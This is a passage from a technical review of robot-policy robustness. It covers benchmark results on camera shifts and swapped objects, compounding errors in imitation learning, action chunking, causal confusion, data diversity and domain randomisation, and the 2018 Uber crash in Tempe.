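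Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were not small. The camera could be up to twice as far away, or shifted by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. A person could still find the bowl in the new picture with little trouble, so a policy that fails has usually misused information that was in the picture.

Models with a second camera on the robot's wrist did better when the main camera was moved. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7 percent of the time, while a version without the wrist camera managed 16.8 percent. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43 and 67 percent of the tasks. Some of the apparent robustness to a moved main camera therefore comes from the wrist camera, whose view hasn't changed.

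Even a strong model can fail abruptly as conditions worsen. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of simulated disturbance at three strengths, in 93,800 runs. π0.5 had the best average success rate under disturbance, but that was 62.7 percent, down from 97.0 percent in normal conditions. It kept 67 percent of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 36 percent under medium blur, and almost none under strong blur. Strong blur destroys information, so that failure is partly a sensing failure. Competing text in the instruction is a clearer example of a model misusing the information it has. Even the mildest form reduced two models' success rates almost to zero, while the other five kept at least 60 percent of their normal rates.

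A success rate also doesn't measure how the robot completed the task. Higham and colleagues show a run in which π0.5 dropped the bowl, picked it up again and put it on the plate, which the benchmark counts as a success. In their tests with a moved camera, π0.5 and another model, VLANeXt, succeeded about equally often, 69.7 and 68.0 percent of the time. But π0.5's successful runs took 22.5 percent longer than on the original tasks and involved 37.8 percent more opening and closing of the gripper, while for VLANeXt the increases were 4.2 and 2.5 percent. If the robot were moving a full cup instead of a bowl, that difference would matter more than the success rate.

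### Changes that call for a different action

Some changes, such as a repainted wall or a reworded instruction, leave the movement learned in training correct. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls these nuisance changes. A counterfactual change, such as two objects trading places or the instruction naming another object, requires a different movement. A policy that never adapts its choice of action can still score well on average across both kinds of change.

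Chen, Hou and colleagues measured the two kinds separately, using the simulated tasks of LIBERO-PRO. They first had to repair the test. When the benchmark changed an instruction, its released code still passed the original wording to the policy, and then judged the result by the new task. The scores that Zhou and colleagues published for changed instructions therefore need some caution. With the error corrected, the average success rates over the four groups of tasks were:

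| Condition | Movement needed | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | Familiar | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | Familiar | 96% | 92% |
| Objects with a new appearance | Familiar | 87% | 77% |
| Objects in swapped positions | Different | 27% | 1% |
| New task | Different | 26% | 20% |

The new tasks were feasible. A simple program that knew every object's true position completed 90 of 100 tasks in a group where π0.5 completed 11 percent.

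An annotator watched 381 runs of π0.5 under specially designed changes and compared the robot's movements with those in the training data. In 69 percent of the runs the robot followed a behaviour familiar from training, in 27 percent it did what the change required, at least approximately, and in 4 percent its movement became incoherent. Most of the familiar behaviours belonged to the original task, but in 15 percent of all runs the robot carried out another task from its training. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the runs and agreed with the first in 91 percent of cases on whether the behaviour was familiar.

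The 69 percent is, if anything, a low estimate of how often the policy fails to choose a new action, because the tests included two kinds of change for which the familiar behaviour could still be right. Without them, the figure is 87 percent. GR00T-N1.7 followed a familiar behaviour in 73 percent of the same 381 tests, though its movements became incoherent more often, in 13 percent.

When the researchers moved the target object by 10 centimetres, π0.5 found it in 25 of 30 runs, so it was not simply repeating a recording. When they swapped the target with another object, the robot usually went to the target's old place and picked up whatever was there. In all nine runs where they swapped the objects and also shifted the wrong one by 10 centimetres, the robot followed the wrong object to its new position. It used its camera to guide the hand, but not to check which object it was reaching for.

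In an even plainer case, also in simulation, Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene and then told a robot to put the bottle in a basket. The arm reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing.

### How an instruction retrieves a movement

Chen, Hou and colleagues explain these errors by underspecification. A policy that understands the task uses the instruction and the scene together to choose its movement. A policy could instead find the training instruction most like the one it has received, k(l), and carry out the movement that went with it:

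π(a | o, l) = π(a | k(l))

In the training data, each instruction came with a narrow range of movements, so a policy of this second kind fits the demonstrations almost as well as the first. The formula is an idealisation, since π0.5 clearly uses its camera to correct its aim, but it explains why a policy that can handle new wording fails when two objects are swapped. The instruction is the same, so the policy retrieves the same movement. The formula also explains why the errors look so assured, since the robot is repeating a movement it has practised many times, as smoothly as it did in training.

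If the account is right, more demonstrations of the same kind should not fix the problem. When the researchers increased the training data from a quarter of the LIBERO demonstrations to all of them, the success rate with swapped objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below the rate on the original tasks.

The researchers also tested the account inside the network. π0.5 first combines the camera images and the instruction into an internal summary, which a separate part of the network uses to produce movements. At every step of a run, the researchers replaced this summary with one computed from the opening image and instruction of a different task, while leaving the real scene and instruction unchanged. The arm ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, which never happened in 200 runs without the replacement. In the same experiment on GR00T-N1.7, it did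 so in 121 of 200 runs.

The internal summary therefore directs the choice of target. But the robot never completed the other task, and it stopped completing its own, probably in part because the frozen summary left it without a live view. The replacement summary contained both an image and an instruction, so the experiment cannot show which one redirected the arm. A further test replaced each part separately, using images recorded on a real robot arm but without moving the arm. Replacing only the instruction's part changed the predicted target in about three quarters of 48 cases, and replacing only the image's part did so in about a fifth.

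Other researchers attribute more of a policy's behavior to the image. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, and its success rate in one group of LIBERO tasks hardly changed. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) cut connections inside π0.5 in simulation. Success fell to between 0 and 4 percent when the part that produces movements was cut off from the images, but stayed above 96 percent in three of the four groups of tasks when that part was cut off from the instruction.

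These results are more consistent than they appear, because the instruction can still influence the movement indirectly. The network mixes it with the images before the movement part reads them. When Shi and colleagues prevented this mixing, success stayed above 70 percent in two groups of tasks but fell to 11.5 percent in a group called Goal, where all ten tasks share the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. In the other groups, the layout of the objects is usually enough to identify the task. A policy seems to rely on whichever clue identified the task in training, and neither clue is enough when the right action depends on a new combination of the two.

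Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation, but Chen, Hou and colleagues found the same pattern on a real UR5e, a common industrial arm. They trained a policy on 400 demonstrations with the objects in one layout. It succeeded in all 40 trials in that layout and in 19 of 20 with a reworded instruction, but in only 3 of 40 with the objects in new positions. When they spread the same number of demonstrations over four layouts and used a training method that paired them, the policy succeeded in 35 of 40 trials with new positions. The failure therefore came largely from the choice of examples rather than from the arm, the cameras or the size of the network. The trials measured whether the robot completed its task, but not whether it caused harm.

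### The same lift for a heavier object

Mass matters for safety because a heavy object can slip or swing if a robot lifts it too fast. People allow for this by lifting heavier objects more slowly. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) tested in simulation whether VLAs do the same.

Xu filled containers from the LIBERO tasks without changing their shape. A carton of milk, for instance, went from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. The camera cannot show that a closed carton is full, so the instructions for closed containers included this fact, as in "pick up the full carton of milk". For open mugs and bowls, the instructions stayed the same and the camera showed coffee or soup inside. Six models each attempted 23 tasks, 20 times per task under each condition.

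To see whether the models adapted, Xu compared the first ten commands after the grasp. The measure was

R = (average difference between runs with the original and the full container) / (average difference between runs within the same condition)

Most values of R were close to 1, which means the change affected the lift no more than chance variation does. With coffee in the mug, π0.5's R for vertical movement was 1.07, so it lifted the heavier mug much as it had lifted the empty one. Its success rate with open containers fell from 90 to 77 percent, and in one example the mug dropped out of the gripper.

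Three models did change their lift, but the changes did not track mass. SmolVLA lifted more slowly whether the instruction called a container full or empty, so it was evidently reacting to the unfamiliar wording. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster when the contents were visible.

The models contain some information about mass. A simple statistical test of a model's internal activity while it processed an object's name could pick the heavier of two objects 19 percentage points more often than chance. The same kind of test identified an object's general category, such as food or tool, 41 points above chance. The information about mass is weaker, and little of it seems to affect the motor commands.

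LIBERO may be part of the reason, because it gives every object the same density. In training, a mug's mass therefore depended only on its size, and lifting a full mug more gently had no advantage. Xu suggests that a broader cause is how demonstrations are recorded. The people operating the robots mainly try to complete the task, and one style of lifting works for many objects.

The experiment is a limited guide to real robots. The heaviest container weighed only 648 grams, and the usual lift was often good enough. For three of the models, including π0.5, Xu counted only commands that the model had planned before the container's weight could affect its view of the scene. For those models, the test shows whether they prepare for a heavy object, but not how well they correct themselves once the arm begins to lag.

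### The collision in Tempe

A machine can also misuse what it senses because people left a situation out of its design. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked her bicycle across a wide road. Uber's software combined trained components with rules written by engineers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's behaviour in a 2019 report.

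The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. A car at that speed can stop on a dry road in less than half that distance. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching labels several times.

The software used each object's label to help predict its movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it did not detect that something had been moving steadily across the road for several seconds. The NTSB found that the design made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Herzberg was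 about 110 metres from the nearest one.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres because false alarms had been making the car brake unnecessarily. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The design relied on a safety driver to take over in such cases, but the driver had been watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to stay off while its own system was driving.

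The software in Tempe kept changing its labels for more than four seconds, a sign of uncertainty that is absent when a VLA reaches smoothly for the wrong object. But the software had no rule for slowing down in response to those changes.

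## How small errors carry a machine into unfamiliar situations

A machine can also reach unfamiliar states through its own actions, even in the same aisle and the same light as its training runs. Suppose people recorded the warehouse robot's training data by driving it down the middle of each aisle. A small steering error puts the robot 10 centimetres to the left, where the data contain few examples, so its next error is likely to be larger. It may soon be heading for a shelf at an angle that no demonstration covered. A safety filter that overrides one of the robot's actions can also put it in a position unlike those in its training data.

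The robot in this example learns by imitation, as most VLAs do. Its network learns to reproduce the actions that an expert, usually a person, took in recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each pair of observation and action as a separate example. Training therefore measures errors only in states the expert visited, but when the robot is in use, the network's own actions determine which states come next.

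### One mistake and the steps after it

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this difference can hurt performance. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the states an expert visits. If it returned to those states immediately after every mistake, it would make about εT mistakes over the task.

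At the other extreme, the first mistake leads to states that no demonstration covered, and the policy gets every later step wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation for this case. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, which is at most ε. That mistake spoils step t and everything after it, or T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all possible values of t gives

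expected number of wrong steps ≤ ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ εT²

If the warehouse robot chooses ten actions a second and errs once in a thousand, the expected number of wrong steps is:

| Length of run | Immediate recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (100 steps) | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 seconds (200 steps) | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 40 seconds (400 steps) | 0.4 | 70.5 |

Without recovery, doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the damage.

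Most real tasks lie between the two columns. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound that takes recovery into account. Let u be the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss over the whole task is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T when recovery is quick. But here ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, few of which appear in ordinary demonstrations.

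### Expert corrections

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, collects the missing examples. After training on the expert's demonstrations, the policy controls the machine while software records the states the machine reaches. The expert then supplies the right action for each of these states, and the policy trains again on the old and new examples. The cycle repeats until the training data include examples of how to recover from the mistakes the policy tends to make.

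In a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, a policy trained only on a person's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help because they were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, which added one lap per round, the policy stopped falling off. In a version of Super Mario Bros., a policy trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further back, so the demonstrations never included that position.

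A fall in a game does no damage, but a warehouse robot would have to make its early mistakes near real shelves. An expert's corrections also can't help when the robot can't recover. If it has driven off a loading dock, the mistake affects the rest of the task, however good the expert is. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* accordingly proves that in the worst case DAgger, which trains on such corrections, does no better than behaviour cloning, which only copies the expert's demonstrations.

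### Errors that grow exponentially

The calculation with ε treats each action as either right or wrong. This works for pressing a button, but a learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. Almost every action then counts as wrong, ε is close to 1, and the bound is too loose to be useful. For continuous actions, the analysis has to account for how large an error is and whether it grows.

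Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, studied systems in which errors would seem harmless. An exponentially stable system recovers from a disturbance as a ball in a bowl recovers from a nudge. After t steps, the remaining deviation is at most Cρᵗ times the original, where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. They required the machine to be stable in this way both without control and under the expert's control.

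Even so, they proved that for some such systems every "simple" imitator has an expected cost in use of at least

c · min(1.05ᵀ · εₙ, limit)

Here εₙ is the error that a learner can achieve on the expert's own states after n demonstrations, c is a constant, and the limit depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. A policy is simple in this sense if its average action varies smoothly with the state, it has no memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. The result holds for any method that learns from the demonstrations alone.

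The proof uses two systems, A and B, that behave identically in every demonstration. Their state can deviate in two directions, but the demonstrations contain deviations in only one. Deviations in the other direction require opposite corrections in A and B, much as a driver reversing with a trailer has to turn the wheel the opposite way from a driver without one.

Let a be the policy's correction for each unit of deviation in the direction that the demonstrations do not cover. In one version of the paper's example, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B:

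| Policy's correction | a | Multiplier in A | Multiplier in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as A's expert | −1.5 | 0 | −2.375 |
| Same as B's expert | 0.875 | 2.375 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 1.5 | −0.875 |
| Halfway between the experts | −0.3125 | 1.1875 | −1.1875 |

A minus sign means the deviation switches sides. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so whatever the value of a, at least one has a size of 1.1875 or more. Even with the best compromise value of a, a deviation can grow about 31-fold in 20 steps.

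A is stable when nothing controls it, because movement in one direction counteracts movement in the other. Both experts cancel this interaction in the direction that the demonstrations cover, so a policy that imitates them removes what was keeping A stable. A deviation then grows unless something corrects it. The first small deviation comes from another region of states, where the right action follows a complicated curve that a finite number of demonstrations cannot determine exactly.

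In a simulation of the paper's difficult system, a policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in use rose. An engineer who watched only the held-out error would have thought the policy was improving.

The result is worse if the machine may be unstable without control, like a balancing robot that topples when its motors stop. The expert can still keep the machine stable, but the factor becomes 2ᵀ, up to a fixed limit, and applies to every policy, including those with memory or elaborate randomness. This requires only that the state have enough dimensions for the length of the task. Better software cannot avoid this without different demonstrations or further contact with the expert or the machine.

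In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to one action in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and followed its effect for 24 steps. Depending on the task and how the test states were chosen, the deviation clearly grew, at a rate that would at least double it, in 3 to 31 percent of states. It clearly shrank, by half or more, in at most 6 percent. Most of the growth came in the first few steps and then levelled off instead of continuing exponentially, but the errors rarely faded. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step seldom made a growing deviation shrink instead.

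### More varied demonstrations and less simple policies

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that behaviour cloning can work well if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Errors then grow by a factor that is only proportional to the length of the task, even if the machine is unstable without control. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, obtain that spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations. The noise pushes the machine off course, so the recording includes the expert's recovery. Unlike DAgger, this method does not require the expert to return after each round of training.

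Another way to avoid this problem is to let the policy's randomness depend on the state. In the example with systems A and B, a policy could choose at random between the two experts' corrections at every step. Half the time it chooses correctly and the deviation vanishes. After ten steps the deviation remains in only one run in 1,024, but in that run it is about 5,700 times its original size. This makes the method a poor choice if one large swing could hurt someone.

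Diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into actions much as flow matching does, can represent this kind of randomness. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, these policies did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and better still when they produced several actions at a time.

### Action chunks and their price

Researchers call such a batch of actions an action chunk. While a chunk runs, the policy does not respond to deviations, so it cannot amplify them, and in a stable system they fade by themselves. Zhang and colleagues proved that long enough chunks prevent deviations from growing exponentially in such systems. They argue that many robot arms are stable in this way because a low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards its commanded position. However, Goyal's measurements suggest that clear fading is uncommon in practice.

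In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on the LIBERO tasks. On the Libero-10 group, the policies succeeded 19.8 percent of the time when they chose one action at a time and 88.7 percent when they chose actions in chunks. Policies that chose a new action at every step, but based it on an observation from several steps earlier, succeeded 86.8 percent of the time.

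Acting on older observations may help because the robot had drifted less when its sensors recorded them, so they are more like the training data. It also helps with human habits such as pausing before pulling a drawer open, because a policy that receives only the current observation has no record of how long the pause has lasted. On a real robot arm, a fixed delay gave only part of the benefit of action chunks, but choosing the delay at random at each step gave all of it.

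This outdated information also slows the response to a new hazard. If the warehouse robot ran one-second chunks with no separate system to stop it, its stopping distance on a dry floor would rise from 1.6 metres to as much as 3.6. *REACT* (2026) describes a rice-pouring test in which a robot arm using long chunks kept pouring after the rice had passed the mark. Simply shortening the chunks also failed, partly because it gave the policy more chances to switch between different ways of doing the task.

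According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), computing the next chunk of actions while the current one runs cuts π0's reaction time from as much as a second to 50–70 milliseconds.

In *CALVIN-MAX*, Pakdamansavoji (2026) changed simulated scenes while ten policies were carrying out a task, which lowered their success rates by 4.4 to 9.9 percentage points. Moving an object or inserting an obstacle mid-movement lowered success about as much as making the same change before the task began, so the policies' main difficulty was acting in the changed scene rather than reacting quickly enough. However, the test counted completed tasks, and a robot that knocks into a moved block can often still finish. A slow reaction would matter much more if a person were in the block's place.

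### When extra information makes driving worse

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that chunks mainly make up for a lack of memory. Human demonstrators draw on what happened earlier, while most imitation policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. When Zeng and colleagues gave policies a long enough history, chunks no longer helped, and policies that chose a new action at every step did best. This would remove much of the trade-off, but a policy can also learn the wrong lesson from a history.

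*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees both the road and the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, because the two nearly always occur together in the recordings of human driving. When that policy drives the car, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking. A policy that sees only the road has to learn to brake in response to what is there, such as a pedestrian. Causal confusion is a form of underspecification, made worse because the policy's own actions produce the misleading clue.

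A policy trained to imitate a driver can learn to repeat the driver's previous action, and ordinary tests hardly detect this. Suppose a driver brakes for two seconds once a minute, and the recording contains ten actions a second. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends, or twice in 600 actions. It scores 99.7 percent on the recorded data, but it would never start braking if it drove the car. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread.

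The dashboard light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues found the same effect in simple control tasks and video games. When they displayed the previous action in a corner of the screen in Pong, the policy predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. They also cite an earlier experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V, in which a policy that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one without them. However, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy. Collision counts varied widely, so that difference is less certain than the averages suggest.

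One remedy for a network that relies on the wrong inputs is to train it to work with any subset of them, then find out which subset leads to good behaviour. Each subset gives a different version of the network, and asking an expert about the states where the versions disagree most takes far fewer questions than DAgger. Without an expert to ask, the versions have to control the machine while someone scores the results. A version that brakes only when the brake light is already on would then fail to stop, which would expose the mistake.

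## Training for a wider range of conditions

If a policy fails because its training data left out a condition, the most direct remedy is to add it. Engineers can record more varied demonstrations, randomize a simulator's settings, generate scenes that nobody has recorded, or let the machine keep learning while it works. These methods all widen the training distribution, but some help more than others, and they can only add conditions that a person or process has selected.

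### More homes rather than more hours

In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence measured how the variety of training locations affects a model's performance in new ones. It trained versions of the model on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, then tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms that none of them had seen. Each version saw the same number of distinct samples, so that the amount of data would not affect the comparison. Average performance on four chores, including making a bed and putting dishes in a sink, generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a model trained on data from the test rooms themselves.

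This result depended on other data too. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing household work. The rest included recordings of other robots, and pictures and text from the web. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.5* (2025), the robot's success rate at putting unfamiliar kinds of objects into a drawer was 94 percent with the full mixture, 74 percent without the web data, and 31 percent without recordings of stationary robots in other homes. Even with the full mixture, the robot could not work unfamiliar drawer handles, and its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was meant to wipe.

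The humanoid-robot company Figure published a larger test in September 2026. A robot running its Helix 2.5 model worked in 30 homes near San Francisco that had supplied no training data. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robot completed 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a matched model that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. The robot had practised all three chores in the test elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new.

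The robot succeeded in 67 percent of trials at making beds, 62 percent at folding towels and 40 percent at tidying toys, according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*. To succeed at tidying, it had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, according to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. A robot that handles each of 14 toys correctly 94 percent of the time would finish only about 42 percent of such trials. Any intervention by a person for safety also counted as a failure, so the overall failure rate of 44 percent does not distinguish a badly folded towel from a dangerous movement.

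### Variety of the right kind

In other experiments, too, variety in the training data mattered more than repetition. *RoboPocket* (2026) describes a study by Hu and colleagues in which performance in new surroundings followed a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Adding environments and objects helped much more than adding demonstrations in each scene. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) likewise found that adding tasks helped more than adding demonstrations per task.

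But extra tasks don't always help. In *MESA*, a simulated benchmark, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) added ten demonstrations from each of 736 further tasks to a training set of 7,000, without increasing the number of training steps. The model π0.5 showed no significant change in any of the five groups of tests. An older model, π0, improved from 42 to 54 percent when objects lay on a part of the table they had not occupied in training, but did not improve significantly in the other groups. The added tasks used familiar kinds of movement with different objects, so they may not have taught the distinctions that the tests required.

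### Pairs of scenes that need different actions

Chen, Hou and colleagues chose their extra examples to remove one particular error, in which the instruction alone selects a familiar movement. Their method, equivariant counterfactual training (ECT), pairs demonstrations that share an instruction l but differ in the observation o and in the right action a:

(o, l, a) and (o′, l, a′),  with a ≠ a′

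"Equivariant" means that the action should change in step with the scene. To make the pairs in LIBERO, software mirrors or shifts the objects in a recorded scene and changes the recorded path of the robot's hand to match. It then replays the new path in the simulator, records the resulting actions and keeps them only if the robot completes the task. Each training update uses both members of a pair:

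loss = L(o, l, a) + L(o′, l, a′)

Here L is the usual measure of how far the policy's output is from the demonstration. A policy that used only the instruction would give the same output for both scenes, so it could not fit both demonstrations.

The researchers compared three versions of π0.5, all with the language part of the network frozen and the same amount of training. Their success rates with swapped objects were:

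| Group of LIBERO tasks | Original data | With added scenes | With added scenes, trained in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 53% | 72% | 74% |
| Object | 38% | 71% | 71% |
| Goal | 41% | 52% | 56% |
| Long | 13% | 30% | 35% |
| Average | 36% | 56% | 59% |

Most of the gain came from the added scenes rather than from training on them in pairs. Pairing can matter more when the data already contain suitable scenes. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, the robot completed five tasks in a row in 76 percent of runs with pairing, up from 58 percent, without any new demonstrations.

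On the real UR5e arm, varying the layout also accounted for most of the improvement at unseen positions. It raised successes from 3 to 30 in 40 trials, and adding pairing raised them to 35. In the familiar conditions, success fell slightly, to 37 of 40 trials.

In an early version of the method, the researchers mirrored each scene in the Object group from front to back, and success on the unaltered tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. The mirroring changed the movement the robot had to make but left the most prominent objects in much the same parts of the image, so the policy received conflicting demonstrations for nearly identical pictures. It could no longer rely on the instruction, and the scene gave it no clear clue either. Mirroring from left to right instead, or shifting the objects in addition to mirroring from front to back, made the pictures easier to tell apart and restored normal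 performance.

Pairing runs on wet and dry floors likewise cannot help the warehouse robot if its sensors give the same readings on both.

ECT also corrects the robot's behavior only for the details that its examples vary. In the Spatial group, the added scenes changed where the robot should put a bowl, but every instruction still named the bowl. When a test instruction gave a new destination, the robot wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 runs, down from 29. When the instruction named another object, the robot still picked up the bowl. Average success on entirely new tasks rose only from 21 to 28 percent.

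### Randomised simulation

A simulator can supply conditions that would be slow, costly or dangerous to create with a real machine. In randomised simulation, often called domain randomisation, software draws new conditions ξ for each run, such as the floor's friction, an object's mass, the lighting or the camera's position. Training then looks for the policy π with the best average score:

maximise E[score(π, ξ)],  with ξ drawn from p

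Researchers hope that the real world will resemble another draw from the distribution p. This requires p to cover real conditions and the simulator to calculate their effects correctly. Two Physical Intelligence researchers argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simulated data alone cannot prepare a model for the complexity of physical surroundings.

The choice of p also determines how cautious the policy becomes. Suppose the warehouse robot cannot sense water. It loses 1 point for driving slowly and 50 for a collision, and at full speed it collides on wet floors but not on dry ones. Driving slowly then gives a better average score if more than 2 percent of the simulated floors are wet. Training that works correctly will therefore produce a fast robot that hits obstacles on wet floors if 1 percent of the simulated floors are wet, and a slow robot that stops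 in time if 5 percent are.

Camera positions are easier to randomise, because moving a camera leaves the right action unchanged. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, reset a simulator to stored moments from LIBERO demonstrations and rendered each one from the normal camera and from a moved one. They trained π0.5 on both images and penalised differences between its outputs for the two. The policies had no wrist camera as a backup. On the moved-camera tests of LIBERO-Plus, success was 17 percent after training with the normal camera only, 80 percent with the paired images, and 87 percent when the penalty was added. On a real robot, with camera positions not used in training, the method raised success from 53 to 74 percent.

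In a harder test on a real arm, much of the problem remained. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, built a model that predicts the movement as seen from the camera and separately estimates how the camera is turned relative to the robot. A fixed geometric formula then combines the two:

Δp_robot = R · Δp_camera

Here Δp is the intended movement of the hand and R is the estimated rotation. If someone turns the camera, only R should have to change. Turning it by 15 degrees reduced π0's success rate from 63 to 16 percent and the new model's from 79 to 29 percent. The new model did better at every angle measured. The researchers did not measure larger angles systematically, because both models did poorly there.

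Robustness to one change may not carry over to others. *VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model designed for variable cameras. The model beat π0.5 by 53 percent to 36 in clean simulated scenes, but only by 23 percent to 22 in randomised ones.

### Generated scenes

An ordinary simulator contains only what engineers have built into it. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict the next sensor readings, given the machine's actions. Engineers can then train a policy inside those predictions. *The Waymo World Model* (2026) describes one based on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce laser-scanner readings as well as camera images.

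This lets Waymo simulate events that its cars have never recorded. An article on the site techyes gives a tornado, an elephant on the road and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture as examples. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by then. Even over that distance, they may have encountered few or no such events.

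The weakness is that the predictions have to be right in conditions where there are few recordings to check them against. Videos show what a flood looks like, but rarely how well tyres grip under the water. If a generated car rolls smoothly through a flood that would carry a real one away, a policy that practises there may learn to drive into floods. *RoboJEPA* (2026) found that the prediction error of its robot world models falls predictably as computing power grows. This is encouraging, but the result is for average error on two robot datasets and is little evidence about events that neither contains. Developers also have to think of including events such as floods in training, or build a search that finds them.

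### Adaptation during use

A machine can also adjust after training, most simply without any change to its network. If the warehouse robot trains on many simulated floors, with its recent wheel speeds and motor commands as part of its input, it can learn during training to treat slipping wheels as a sign of low friction. When its wheels later slip on a real floor, it can brake earlier from then on.

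People can also coach a robot through a new task. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), researchers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. On its own, the robot completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used the instructions recorded during several coached attempts to train the part of the system that chooses the steps. After that, the robot could do the task without a coach.

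A search of the training data found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some related examples from a public dataset. The accompanying paper, *π0.7* (2026), acknowledges that truly new behaviour is hard to distinguish from a recombination of familiar skills. This makes it harder to predict which new tasks will work, though the difference itself may not matter to a user.

General-purpose AI models offer another route. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected one to a humanoid robot with ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model chose which skill to use, received a report of the outcome and changed its plan when an action failed.

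All these methods need feedback from the new situation, often from a failed attempt. A robot can drop a sweet potato and try again, but if the warehouse robot first discovers the water while braking for a person, it learns too late to stop safely. When a machine changes its own policy, tests of the earlier version also become weaker evidence. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws for robots mostly cover training before deployment or extra computation during a single task, and don't directly describe a robot that keeps learning.

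### Can scale make unfamiliar conditions unimportant?

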